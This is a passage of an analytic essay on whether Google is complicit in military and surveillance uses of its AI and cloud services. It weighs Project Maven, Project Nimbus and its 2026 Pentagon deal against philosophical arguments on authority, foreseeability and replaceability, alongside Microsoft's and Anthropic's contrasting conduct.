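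Estlund also accepts that a jailer may resign with due notice. Google did roughly that when it let its Maven contract run out. His argument against a jailer who leaves the cell unlocked would also apply to a supplier that signed a contract and then secretly made its software fail on missions the supplier disliked.

Google could best use Estlund's argument to make a weaker claim, that a company is free to refuse but may also trust a democratic government to have judged properly. A company can't investigate every campaign, and the government often knows more about an enemy. But Estlund's second condition requires that the soldier have no significant information that the government has not considered, and Google probably knows things about Gemini's errors that the Pentagon doesn't. Google can defer to the government about whether a threat exists, but it has no reason to defer about whether its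 own model can be trusted to summarise a target file.

The democratic process also has to work. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July 2026 that the Pentagon had withheld the substance of its classified AI contracts from Congress. Voters and legislators can hardly have judged terms they have not seen, and their approval of defence spending in general is not a decision about what Gemini may do.

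### Lawful orders, foreign victims and corporate vetoes

Estlund holds that an order can be lawful and carry no moral authority, though others who rely on authority often treat lawful uses as rightful. A contract for any lawful government purpose therefore does not show that a supplier is morally free to help with every purpose it permits.

Renzo argues that people in another country have no duty to defer to a government that attacks them. They did not vote for it and can't vote it out. An innocent person convicted by a fair court, by contrast, lives under its authority and may have a duty to accept the verdict. An American election can give Americans reasons to defer to their government, but it doesn't give a family in Minab a reason to accept the death of a child.

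Estlund could answer that the soldier who obeyed may have done nothing wrong, even though the victim was wronged and the family has a just complaint against the government. But that answer depends on the soldier's duty to obey. A company that chose its customer can't rely on it, so the company still has to justify its own part to the people harmed.

The strongest counterargument is that a company that vetoes defence policy isn't accountable to voters either. Google's executives might refuse to help defend an ally because they feared losing customers elsewhere, or allow a cruel use because it paid well. Even executives with good intentions would not be accountable to voters. If only one or two companies had capable models, their refusal could deprive an elected government of AI for its defence.

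This is a good reason to distrust corporate control over operations, but a refusal to sell is seldom a veto. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, so one more refusal would not have ended its use of AI. Estlund recognizes that if every replacement jailer could resign on the spot, nobody would have to carry out the sentence. A jailer who gives notice allows the authorities time to find someone else. Likewise, a supplier can state its limits before signing, and the government can accept them or buy elsewhere. If no company would sell and the government thought the tools essential, the legislature could legally require a company to supply them. The public would then have made the decision, and the company would be closer to the soldier's position and much less responsible for the result.

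Supplying the Pentagon on its own terms is also a political choice by people nobody elected. Google does not become neutral by saying yes.

The government must investigate a wrongful strike, discipline those who ordered it and change the procedures, since Google has no power to do any of this. The government's responsibility is also a reason to expect that commanders will usually deserve much more blame than their suppliers. But it doesn't settle whether Google should have signed the contract, which depends on what Google could have known about the likely uses and what it could have done to prevent the wrongful ones.

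## How much did Google know about the uses, and could it have stopped them?

During Project Maven, Google knew what the analysts would do with its software and could stop working on the project. It gave up much of that knowledge and power in its later contracts. Google's staff had put this in writing before it signed the contract with Israel.

### The Maven emails

In September 2017, just after Google won the Maven work, its defence sales team, cloud scientists and press staff discussed by email whether to announce it. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, urged the sales chief Scott Frohman to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI", according to Business Insider. She feared a press story that Google was "secretly building AI weapons or AI technologies to enable weapons", according to emails obtained by The Intercept. Aileen Black of the sales team expected the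 news to leak and wondered whether Google should release it "on our terms". Google never announced the work, and the press broke the story six months later.

The emails prove that Google's managers saw the connection between object detection and weapons half a year before the employees' protest, but not that they believed they were building weapons. Li was worried about publicity, and people can fear a story without believing it. In the published passages, nobody discusses whom the military might hurt with the software's help.

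In October 2017, General Jack Shanahan, who ran Maven, met 50 members of Google's project team, a week before Google visited the analysts at Beale Air Force Base. He told the team that the Pentagon should never again field anything without AI built in. The team could not have predicted a particular strike, but it knew what its work was for, who would use it and how widely the Pentagon wanted to use AI.

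### What Google's staff wrote about Nimbus

In January 2021, three months before Google won the Nimbus contract, its staff set out the risks and rewards in an internal report. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes this report and another written after Google won. Google expected a data centre built for Israel to bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, from private companies as well as the army.

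The staff warned that customers might use Google's cloud for "the facilitation of human rights violations", and mentioned Israeli activity in the West Bank. They expected Google to have "very limited visibility" into how its software was used. Google could not restrict which services and data the Israeli government, including the defence ministry and the Israeli Security Agency, moved to the cloud. Customers could do anything that did not break the laws applying to them, and Israeli law alone would govern the contract.

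Google had also hired Business for Social Responsibility, a human rights consultancy, to vet the deal. The consultants advised it to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. Google's staff recommended seeking further assurances, and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to accept the risks personally before Google bid. The Intercept could not establish whether Google ever got the assurances. Google did not follow the consultants' advice. By 2022, Israel's defence ministry had access to Google Cloud's full set of AI tools.

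The reports also describe a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances. They would receive government information they could not share with Google, train with the security agencies and take part in joint drills. Google offered no other country such an arrangement at the time. The team complicates the claim that Google does not know what its customer does, because some employees may know but be unable to tell their managers. Google's decision-makers could then be ignorant, but Google agreed to the arrangement that keeps them ignorant. The cleared employees may bear more individual responsibility than colleagues who know nothing.

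Google declined to answer The Intercept's questions and repeated an old statement that it had been "very clear" about the contract and its policies. One of these, the Acceptable Use Policy, forbids customers to violate other people's legal rights. But in the second report, Google's staff treated the policy as a rule against things like computer viruses and sexual imagery. They saw little risk that Israel would breach it, because a government "should not be posting harmful content itself". They also wrote that Israel's requirements would prevail if they conflicted with Google's terms. So the policy Google cites in public gave it little protection against the harm its staff had predicted.

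### Foreseeability and wilful ignorance

A harm is foreseeable if a careful person in the supplier's position would see it as a real possibility, even without knowing when it will happen or to whom. By that standard, Google foresaw harm to Palestinians, because its staff wrote that Israel might use its cloud to violate their rights.

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, the draft that former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner sent to Google's management, sets out three ways a company can count as knowing a fact. The company may actually know it. It may have information that would lead a reasonable person to infer the fact after investigating. Or it may have information that would lead a reasonable person to ask questions, but fail to ask them.

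People are wilfully ignorant when they suspect something and deliberately avoid asking about it. Suppose a stranger offers a courier $5,000 to carry a locked suitcase across a border. The courier suspects it contains drugs and could ask to see inside, but doesn't, so that he can later say truthfully that he never knew. Most people would blame him about as much as if he had known. Unlike a careless courier, who never thinks about what is in the suitcase, he has chosen not to find out.

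Before signing the Nimbus contract, Google hired consultants and listed the dangers, including the danger that it would learn little afterwards about how its services were used. It was therefore not wilfully ignorant when it signed, but a supplier that goes ahead after its own experts have warned it has less excuse than one that never suspected a problem.

The charge of wilful ignorance fits Google's conduct after October 2023 better. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian republished in The Wire, reports that several Israeli security sources confirmed the army had used infrastructure set up through Nimbus extensively. Nimbus customers also include Israel Aerospace Industries, a state-owned weapons maker. Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights told The Intercept that a company has to react when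 the risk of misuse grows. In 2025, the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, instead recommended that shareholders vote down an independent audit of whether customers' surveillance and military uses contribute to human rights harms. It argued that Google's existing oversight was enough.

A board can oppose an audit for ordinary reasons, such as cost or faith in its own staff, and nobody has published evidence that Alphabet's directors wanted to avoid knowing. But Google's staff had already written that the company would see very little, so the directors had poor grounds for thinking existing oversight would reveal abuse. An outside auditor could at least have asked which units were customers and what they were buying.

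### Does a closed network excuse a supplier?

Google says its classified deal of April 2026 gives the Pentagon API access to its models, "including on Google infrastructure". In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner calls this misleading. API access suggests that requests go to Google, which could check them, but he argues that no commander would send mission details to a company's ordinary servers. He guesses that Google supplies machines that run Gemini inside the military's own closed cluster, with no connection back to the company. If he is right, Google can't detect misuse.

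Armies have good reasons for secrecy. When a company agrees not to see a customer's missions, the agreement is meant to protect soldiers and sources rather than shield the company from blame, so the company isn't like the courier who avoids looking in the suitcase. Google can therefore fairly say it didn't know about particular operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was in that position when he told Bloomberg he didn't know whether his company's tools had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab.

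A supplier that won't be able to see how its product is used has to investigate more carefully before it signs, and can't use that lack of visibility as an excuse for harm later. In April 2026 Google knew about Minab and the boat strikes. It also had reason to doubt the Pentagon's internal checks. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, points out that the memorandum classed testing and evaluation among the "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board could waive.

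Missile makers don't watch where their missiles go, and few people demand that they should, but Google loses more by not seeing what its customer does with Gemini. A missile maker knows what a missile does, and its customer can't turn it into something else, whereas Gemini could translate a letter, draw up a list of political suspects or summarise a target file. Missile makers still have to judge their customers before the sale, as Google does.

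Google could have limited the permitted uses without seeing any individual mission. Its spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that it applied its expertise to "logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance, and the defense of critical infrastructure". If these were the uses Google had in mind, it could have asked for a contract limited to them. Instead, it accepted every lawful purpose on a network it probably can't see. Google can be faulted for accepting that secrecy without securing some other protection, though not for accepting the secrecy itself.

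### What Google can refuse under the April agreement

The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". According to the Reuters story carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE, the parties also agree that domestic mass surveillance is something for which the system is "not intended" and "should not be used". The same wording covers autonomous weapons (including target selection) that lack "appropriate" human oversight. Both uses worried employees.

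This wording probably doesn't bind the Pentagon, as legal experts told Fortune. Contracts usually create a duty with words such as "shall not", while "should not" and "not intended" express an expectation. Turner called the sentence "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

Even a binding version would leave a lot out. The word "domestic" excludes surveillance of people in other countries. The weapons clause covers target selection only when there is no "appropriate" human oversight, so an officer could use Gemini to choose targets and then approve them. The public doesn't know what level of oversight counts as appropriate.

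A further clause denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The word "lawful" gives Google little practical room to object to a crime, because the Pentagon decides first whether an operation is lawful, and Google is unlikely to hear about it. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, makes this point about OpenAI's similar deal in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). She explains that the government is the first and often the only interpreter of the law at the time, and that a contractor's remedies usually come too late to matter.

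A company's remedies depend on the type of contract. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that thinks the government has broken the terms normally has to keep working and claim compensation later. But the Pentagon seems to have made many of its AI deals as "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual purchasing rules. The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to these, so the company has only the remedies it negotiated. Anthropic's 2025 award was of this type. Google won an award in the same round and amended an existing contract in April 2026, so its classified deal is probably of this type too.

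Tillipman thinks technical controls may protect better than contract terms, since a filter can block a forbidden request when someone makes it. Google's terms on these controls appear weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google agreed to help adjust its settings and filters at the government's request. The Intercept found that OpenAI's contract has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government had blacked out all of its contents. None of the Google papers released so far has such a section, but the government has not yet released the papers for Google's classified deal.

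Google had some room to bargain. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January memorandum ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days, which Turner calculates as 8 July. Google signed about ten weeks before that deadline. The Pentagon would probably have rejected a firm ban, but Google could have kept negotiating for other protections or declined to sign.

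### The Nimbus terms and the coded payments

Google gave up even more control under Nimbus. The Guardian obtained Israeli finance ministry documents that included a final version of the contract. According to the joint investigation, Google and Amazon may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service. If they cut off service, Israel could sue for breach of contract and impose heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials wanted this protection in case employees, shareholders or foreign courts put pressure on the companies. According to an Israeli government memo, the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract's.

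Google seems to have known that it had little choice about the terms if it wanted the contract. One of its lawyers had warned in an email that it would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Soon after the award, reporters asked a finance ministry lawyer whether the companies could end the service, and the lawyer said that "according to the tender requirements, the answer is no".

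The documents also describe a secret signal. If a foreign court ordered Google to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell anyone, Google would have to send Israel a payment in shekels within 24 hours of handing over the data. The amount would be the country's telephone code followed by zeros, so 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is 1, and 3,900 for Italy, whose code is 39. If Google concluded that the order forbade it even to signal which country had the data, it would have to pay 100,000 shekels, about $30,000, to show that some country had obtained data.

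Former American prosecutors told The Guardian that such payments could break the duty to keep a court order secret. Other experts thought the arrangement might satisfy the letter of the law but not its spirit. Israeli officials wrote that their demands "might collide" with American law.

Google said it was "false" to imply that it had been involved in illegal activity and "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal duties. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law was baseless. In these replies, none of the three denied that the clause exists. Google and Amazon did not answer questions about whether they had used the code, and Google declined to comment on which of Israel's demands it had accepted. No evidence has emerged that Google ever made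 such a payment.

The signal matters to complicity even if Google never uses it. Google's staff had noted that Nimbus obliged the company to "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" foreign governments' requests for data. A court investigation is one of the few ways outsiders could learn whether Israel had used the cloud to commit crimes. A supplier that can't see its customer's conduct should want others to be able to examine it, but Google agreed to help its customer resist outside scrutiny.

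### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli unit

Microsoft had its own contracts with the Israeli military. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli army unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, obtained through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft announced a review by an outside law firm, Covington & Burling, with help from independent technical consultants. Microsoft said in its *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) that its standard terms of service prohibited this use of Azure.

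On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), Smith wrote that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. According to Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025), he said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, and that Microsoft had not looked at the customer's content to find it.

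A supplier can therefore enforce limits against an army without reading its files. Microsoft's terms forbade the use, its contract let it act on them, and it could switch the services off. If the leaked Nimbus terms are accurate, Google can't switch the services off and has no contractual right to act on such a breach. Google and Amazon reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they accepted Israel's conditions.

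Microsoft's power had limits too. It acted only after journalists had published the story, so its own monitoring seems to have either missed a huge store of intercepted calls or failed to prompt action. It cut off only some services. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud, where the Nimbus contract would prevent Amazon from cutting off services as Microsoft had.

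The digital-rights group EFF welcomed Microsoft's step and sent new letters to Google and Amazon about their human rights commitments. Neither company gave a substantive answer.

### What happened when Anthropic refused

Anthropic's Claude was the first model from a leading AI company on the government's classified networks. Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's memorandum put these limits in conflict with Pentagon policy. When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the Pentagon announced on 27 February 2026 that it was designating the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products.

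According to Turner, Hegseth claimed that military contractors had to stop using Claude even in work unrelated to the Pentagon, but later backed down. Turner thinks the claim had already made businesses afraid to use Claude.

Anthropic was able to refuse new terms, but it had little power over how its model was used. The military reportedly went on using Claude in the Iran campaign. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the technology until it found a replacement. Anthropic's limits also would not have ruled out everything that troubles critics of AI targeting, because under a ban on fully autonomous weapons a model could still suggest targets for officers to approve.

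Some legal commentators doubt that such limits can last. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's red lines are no substitute for public law* argues that a new chief executive or board could quietly drop them, and that shareholders may pressure the company once it goes public. Google's weapons pledge, which lasted less than seven years, supports this argument.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and courts have so far reached different results. In August 2026 a federal court in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood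 in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This is a problem for anyone who wants suppliers to supervise the use of their products, because a supplier would need to be able to update, filter or suspend a model to stop a wrongful use. If the ruling survives, a company may be penalised for keeping that ability.

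Google had reason to fear the same designation as Anthropic, and that fear could explain its decision. The ruling can't explain it, because it came five months later. When the Anthropic dispute began, the military already depended on Claude for classified work but did not yet use Gemini for it. If Google had stayed off the classified network, it could not have disabled anything there, so the security argument against it would have been weaker, though the Pentagon might have punished it anyway.

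### What would count as adequate checking?

Turner's draft matches what a customer may do with a model to what the supplier can see and stop.

| Where the model runs | What the supplier can do | Uses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own cloud | Monitor use, update filters, suspend service | Any that meets the rules on human control and profiling |
| The customer's site, connected to the supplier | The same, through the connection | The same |
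| An isolated network | Nothing while the model runs | Narrow tasks such as translation, logistics and maintenance |

Under Turner's rules, Google would supply an isolated network with a model built for one task, with its other abilities removed as far as possible, on a 12-month licence. Turner accepts that a determined customer might recover those abilities, and wants only to make recovery take more effort than it is worth. Google could have given the Pentagon a translation model for its closed networks under these rules, but not the general version of Gemini.

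A supplier that can act quickly can prevent much more misuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a customer misuses a model ten times a month and the supplier finds out immediately. If the supplier can suspend the service within 72 hours, as Turner proposes, about one more misuse will occur. If it can only refuse to renew a yearly licence, there may be up to 120 more, and if it is tied to a five-year contract, up to 600.

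Under the draft, reviewers would also check how human review works in practice by looking at the number of recommendations per officer and the time spent on each. A system fails Turner's test if it recommends targets too fast for anyone to judge each one, even if an officer formally approves them. Where a contract allows all lawful uses, Google would ask to see the legal memoranda behind the intended uses, and a neutral auditor accepted by both sides would verify compliance.

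The Pentagon can reasonably object that a commander can't rely on software that a company may suspend in the middle of a battle, and that a suspension would disrupt justified missions as well as wrongful ones. Suppliers are also poor judges of their own customers, because they lose money when they find a violation. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* proposes that legislators create independent technical bodies with security clearances to verify that safeguards work in classified use. These bodies would do this better than a company's own reviewers, but Google can't create them by itself.

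A contract could still provide for adequate checking without letting Google shut off the model during operations. It would name the forbidden uses and require the military to log how it used the model. To protect secrets, inspectors with security clearance would examine the logs afterwards and tell Google only whether the military had kept to the limits. If it had not, Google could withhold the next update or refuse to renew the contract.

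This depends on the military keeping good records. Central Command could not say whether it had used AI in the al-Qaim strike, which suggests that the military may not. A supplier would therefore have to insist on the logs before it signed. Google proposed limits on use, according to the organisers of the employees' letter, but there is no public evidence that it also proposed a way to check whether the Pentagon was complying.

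## If Google had refused, would anything have been different?

A critic who thinks Google signed on bad terms still has to reckon with the Pentagon's other suppliers. If one of them would have done the work anyway, a refusal might have spared nobody. The replaceability argument turns this thought into a defence:

1. If Google had refused, another company would have supplied an equally good tool.
2. The military would have used that tool in the same way, with the same results.
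3. Helping with a wrong is itself wrong only if it makes the results worse than they would otherwise have been.
4. So Google did nothing wrong by supplying its tool.

Evidence about the Pentagon and the AI industry can support or undermine premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is a moral claim, so people could dispute it even if they knew exactly what would have happened.

### George the chemist

The best-known test of the argument is a story by the British philosopher Bernard Williams in *Against Utilitarianism*. George, a chemist with a new PhD, poor health and small children, can't find work. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to a keener chemist who will probably push the research harder.

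If George refuses, his family stays poor and the weapons probably arrive sooner. Utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, therefore implies that he should take the job. Williams objected that this ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. If George accepts, developing the weapons becomes his own project rather than his rival's. Williams did not think this responsibility always outweighs the consequences. In a companion case, a captain will shoot twenty prisoners unless a visitor shoots one of them, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that the visitor should shoot.

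Kent Walker's defence of the classified deal resembles the colleague's advice, since it implies that governments are better off with responsible suppliers. The advice is good only if George can slow or steer the research from the inside. Google agreed that it can't veto lawful operations, so it has little power to steer anything. Its terms were also no stricter than its rivals'. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence, though OpenAI has published only part of its contract. On these terms Google looks more like the keen rival than like George, and it didn't share his need to support a family.

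### Harms that several people cause together

The philosopher Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to the utilitarian side. His paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", which the journal *Etyka* published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), also begins with a weapons scientist. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly points out that someone else will do it if he doesn't. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover defends the view that only an act's consequences determine whether it is right. Someone who holds that view can accept the scientist's excuse if it is true, but has to check that it is, including whether the replacement would work as well and start as soon.

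Derek Parfit's *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984) argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. The excuse that refusing would have changed nothing can therefore fail even when it is true. Suppose eight people each pour a lethal dose of poison into a village well. Each can truthfully say that their own dose made no difference, but together they killed the villagers, who would be alive if nobody had poured.

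This reply fits the Pentagon's classified networks fairly well. Eight companies agreed to supply AI for them in the spring of 2026, so each can say that the other seven would have been enough. If all eight had refused, the Pentagon would probably have had to build its own models or make do with ones that anyone can download. The reply fits Maven less well, because Palantir took over after Google left. Likewise, George's rival develops no weapons while George has the job, so the two are not causing the harm together.

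Parfit (1988) later withdrew the idea. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, he admitted that "the mistake was mine" and concluded that we never need to appeal to what we do together. The draft defends act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own consequences. A consequentialist can still condemn the poisoners, because a poisoner seldom knows for certain what the others will do. If there is a 10% chance that nobody else will pour, each dose carries a 10% risk of killing a village that would otherwise have lived. The same reasoning applies to a supplier that is fairly sure, but not certain, that a competitor will step in.

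### Who took over Project Maven

The Pentagon did find other suppliers after Google left, and Google helped with the handover. The Intercept (2019) reported that in early March 2019, Walker told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and use Google's basic cloud computing for some of it. He wrote that Google had worked closely with the Pentagon on the transition and that its internal ethics review had approved the new company. Google can hardly cite the ease of this replacement as proof that refusal is futile, since it helped with the replacement and did not try to stop the work.

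Microsoft and Amazon also stepped in, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*. Palantir took over the part of the project that later grew most. Katrina Manson, the historian of Maven, told Hendrix that Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the programme day to day, had first wanted DeepMind and then Google Brain, both Google research laboratories. Neither responded, so he settled for Google's cloud division. He hoped it would build a "Google Earth for war" as well as the recognition software. When Google left, Cukor flew to Palantir and persuaded the company to build the display. Palantir spent six months developing a pilot, in competition with other companies, and it became the Maven Smart System.

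In 2018 Tadjdeh's *Google Versus The Pentagon* reported that current and former officials feared "disastrous effects" from Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven* predicted that the withdrawal was unlikely to impede autonomous weapons, because Microsoft and Amazon had competed for Maven work and faced less resistance from their staff. The magazine's prediction turned out to be much closer to the truth. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the Maven Smart System contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion, through 2029. By March 2026 at least 32 companies were working on Maven and close to 25,000 American personnel were using it.

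Many of the 32 companies do different jobs from Google, such as labelling images or supplying satellite pictures, so Maven did not have 32 possible replacements for it. A supplier can also become harder to replace over time. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson 2023) describes a notice in which the Pentagon justified buying Palantir's software without a competition. If the Pentagon was right that it had no alternative, Palantir could not have excused itself in 2023 by saying that a competitor would otherwise do the work.

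### Who took over from Anthropic

Language models seem to be easier to replace than a whole targeting system. By 2025 the Maven Smart System had a "model hub" that offered versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta's Llama. After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in 2026, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, listed models from xAI and OpenAI among those that Maven used. He also mentioned Nemotron, a family of models that NVIDIA lets anyone download. But the Pentagon gave its forces six months to stop using Anthropic's products, which suggests it didn't expect to switch immediately.

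The replaceability argument is strongest for the classified deal. By the time Google signed in late April, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to let the military use their models for all lawful purposes. If Google had refused, the Pentagon would still have had capable language models, and nobody has shown that Gemini gave it an ability the others lacked.

### What a refusal could still have changed

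A replacement for Google's work may arrive late. In the army's first live exercise with Maven, in 2020, the targeting process took 743 minutes; later versions cut that to under one minute. Manson said the software was "extremely shonky" for years after its first trial in Somalia. Google might have improved it faster, since Cukor regarded the company as the "global A team", but nobody can show how much faster. The Maven team member who blamed Google's resistance for the deaths in Kabul must believe that the delay was substantial. If it was, Google's withdrawal made a difference. Defenders of Maven can't consistently argue both that the withdrawal changed nothing and that it cost lives.

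Whether a delay is good depends on what the tool does. Suppose a targeting system causes four wrongful strikes a year that would not otherwise happen. A refusal that delays it by 18 months prevents six of them, even if a competitor then supplies the same system. If the system instead prevents four wrongful strikes a year, the same delay allows six more.

A refusal can also change whom the customer depends on and how much it pays. Kraus writes that Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and that one member of the Maven team told Manson the project "brought Palantir back to life". So Google's departure probably strengthened a company whose staff were less likely to rebel. But Cukor had used Palantir's software in Afghanistan and might well have brought the company in even if Google had stayed.

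For the 2026 deal, the terms matter more than the technology. A customer with several suppliers can drop any that insists on limits, so each company that accepts "any lawful use" makes it harder for the others to ask for stricter terms. The terms were still changing that spring. After OpenAI's deal led to boycotts and a senior resignation, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it, Nolan reported. If Google had held out for enforceable limits, OpenAI might have won better ones too. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that such contracts set a precedent for more capable systems, and that the terms would be hard to tighten later.

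Williams thought George's decision was too private to set an example, and that other chemists had probably made up their minds already. Google's decisions are public, and its competitors watch them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither acted selfishly. The dilemma is a true one only if neither side's choice affects the other's. Parfit points out that this condition often fails when the parties are few or meet repeatedly, and he mentions nations and business corporations. A handful of AI companies negotiate repeatedly with the Pentagon, so none of them can treat the others' choices as fixed.

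There is little evidence that a refusal persuades competitors to refuse too. Google's public departure from Maven in 2018 did not stop Microsoft or Amazon from working on it, and OpenAI and xAI signed soon after Anthropic refused. The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic probably influenced the other companies more than Anthropic's example did.

### Two suppliers who could replace each other

Suppose companies A and B sell identical targeting software. An army needs one copy, and each company would sell if the other refused. The army uses the software in a strike that wrongly kills ten people, and it could not have carried out the strike without the software.

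| What the companies do | People wrongly killed | Who contributed |
|---|---|---|
| A sells and B would have | 10 | A |
| A refuses and B sells | 10 | B |
| Both refuse | 0 | Neither |

Suppose company A makes a sale that company B would have made if A had refused. Refusing would have changed nothing, but A is still complicit because A is the one that helped. The replaceability argument is wrong because whether refusing would have changed anything doesn't determine who is complicit. If it did, the same reasoning would clear B if B had made the sale instead. Any supplier could then escape responsibility by having a willing competitor, and the more companies were willing to help with a massacre, the less responsible each would be.

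Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* makes a similar objection. Almost any torturer in a repressive regime would have been replaced by somebody else if they had refused, but that does not make torturing permissible.

B's readiness to sell can still reduce A's blame, because it makes A's contribution less central in Lepora and Goodin's sense. If the army was equally likely to buy from either company, A's software was necessary in only half of the likely ways the strike could have happened, so A's centrality falls to 0.5.

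A might complain that it was unlucky, because B was just as willing and escapes blame. In *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, the philosopher Lars Christie considers this kind of luck in war, where people behave identically but only one of them, through factors beyond her control, poses a threat. Some philosophers answer that anyone who risks harming others takes a gamble and can't complain about losing. Christie replies that a fair gamble needs rules that the players understand, and here the rules are what is in dispute. He concludes that people who are responsible for trying to help an unjust war can be liable to attack whether or not their efforts have any effect. If the same reasoning applies to blame, B looks worse and A looks no better. In 2018 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all competed for the Maven work, as PBS News Hour noted, so on this view they look worse than their absence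 from the headlines suggested.

Defenders of the arms trade have used the same excuse for years. Prince Charles allegedly defended an appearance at a Dubai arms fair by saying that someone else would sell weapons if Britain didn't. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* distinguishes exporters who sell only if the sale is unlikely to make a difference from those who would sell regardless. Exporters of the second kind show that they don't care about the people their customers may harm. Google seems to be one of them, since it was already rebuilding its defence business and Walker said it was proud of the work. Nothing public suggests that it signed only because refusing would have made no difference.

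Christensen thinks that even the more careful exporters can do wrong, because the victims may reasonably take the sale as a message that they don't matter. These insults also add up, since ten countries can each insult a regime's victims by offering to sell it the same weapons, even though it will buy them from only one. Being insulted is a much smaller harm than being killed, so this can't be the main objection to supplying an army. And since Christensen is writing about oppressive regimes, many people would deny that the argument applies to the United States. But it gives an example of a sale that wrongs people without raising the death toll.

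### Can Google replace its engineers?

An engineer can make the same excuse as the company: if she leaves, Google will hire someone else. MacAskill (2014) argues that a person's choice among altruistic careers makes a great deal of difference. To estimate the difference an engineer makes by resigning, one has to subtract her replacement's work from the work she would have done. If she does 100 units of work a year, her post stays empty for three months, and her successor then works at 80% of her rate, Google gets 60 units in the first year, so her resignation still reduces the work done by 40 units.

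Whether she contributed is a separate matter, as it was for companies A and B. If she wrote the code that found vehicles in drone footage, she contributed to what the military did with it, even if a colleague would have written it a week later. Williams's point about integrity also applies better to her than to Google, which can easily change its principles. A person can build a life around opposing certain weapons, and taking the job would mean giving that up.

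Engineers are much harder to replace when they act together. About a dozen people resigned over Maven and thousands signed the petition, and Google gave way. It could easily have replaced a dozen employees, but not thousands without serious disruption. Protests on that scale have since become harder to organise.

How easily Google can find replacements depends partly on how many people are willing to do military work. After the Maven protests, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed American AI professionals. It reported in 2020 that most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and more willing if the project had a humanitarian purpose. Companies seem willing too. Andrew Bowne, a lawyer in the American armed forces, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms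 to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). He concluded that they find the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its cumbersome purchasing rules.

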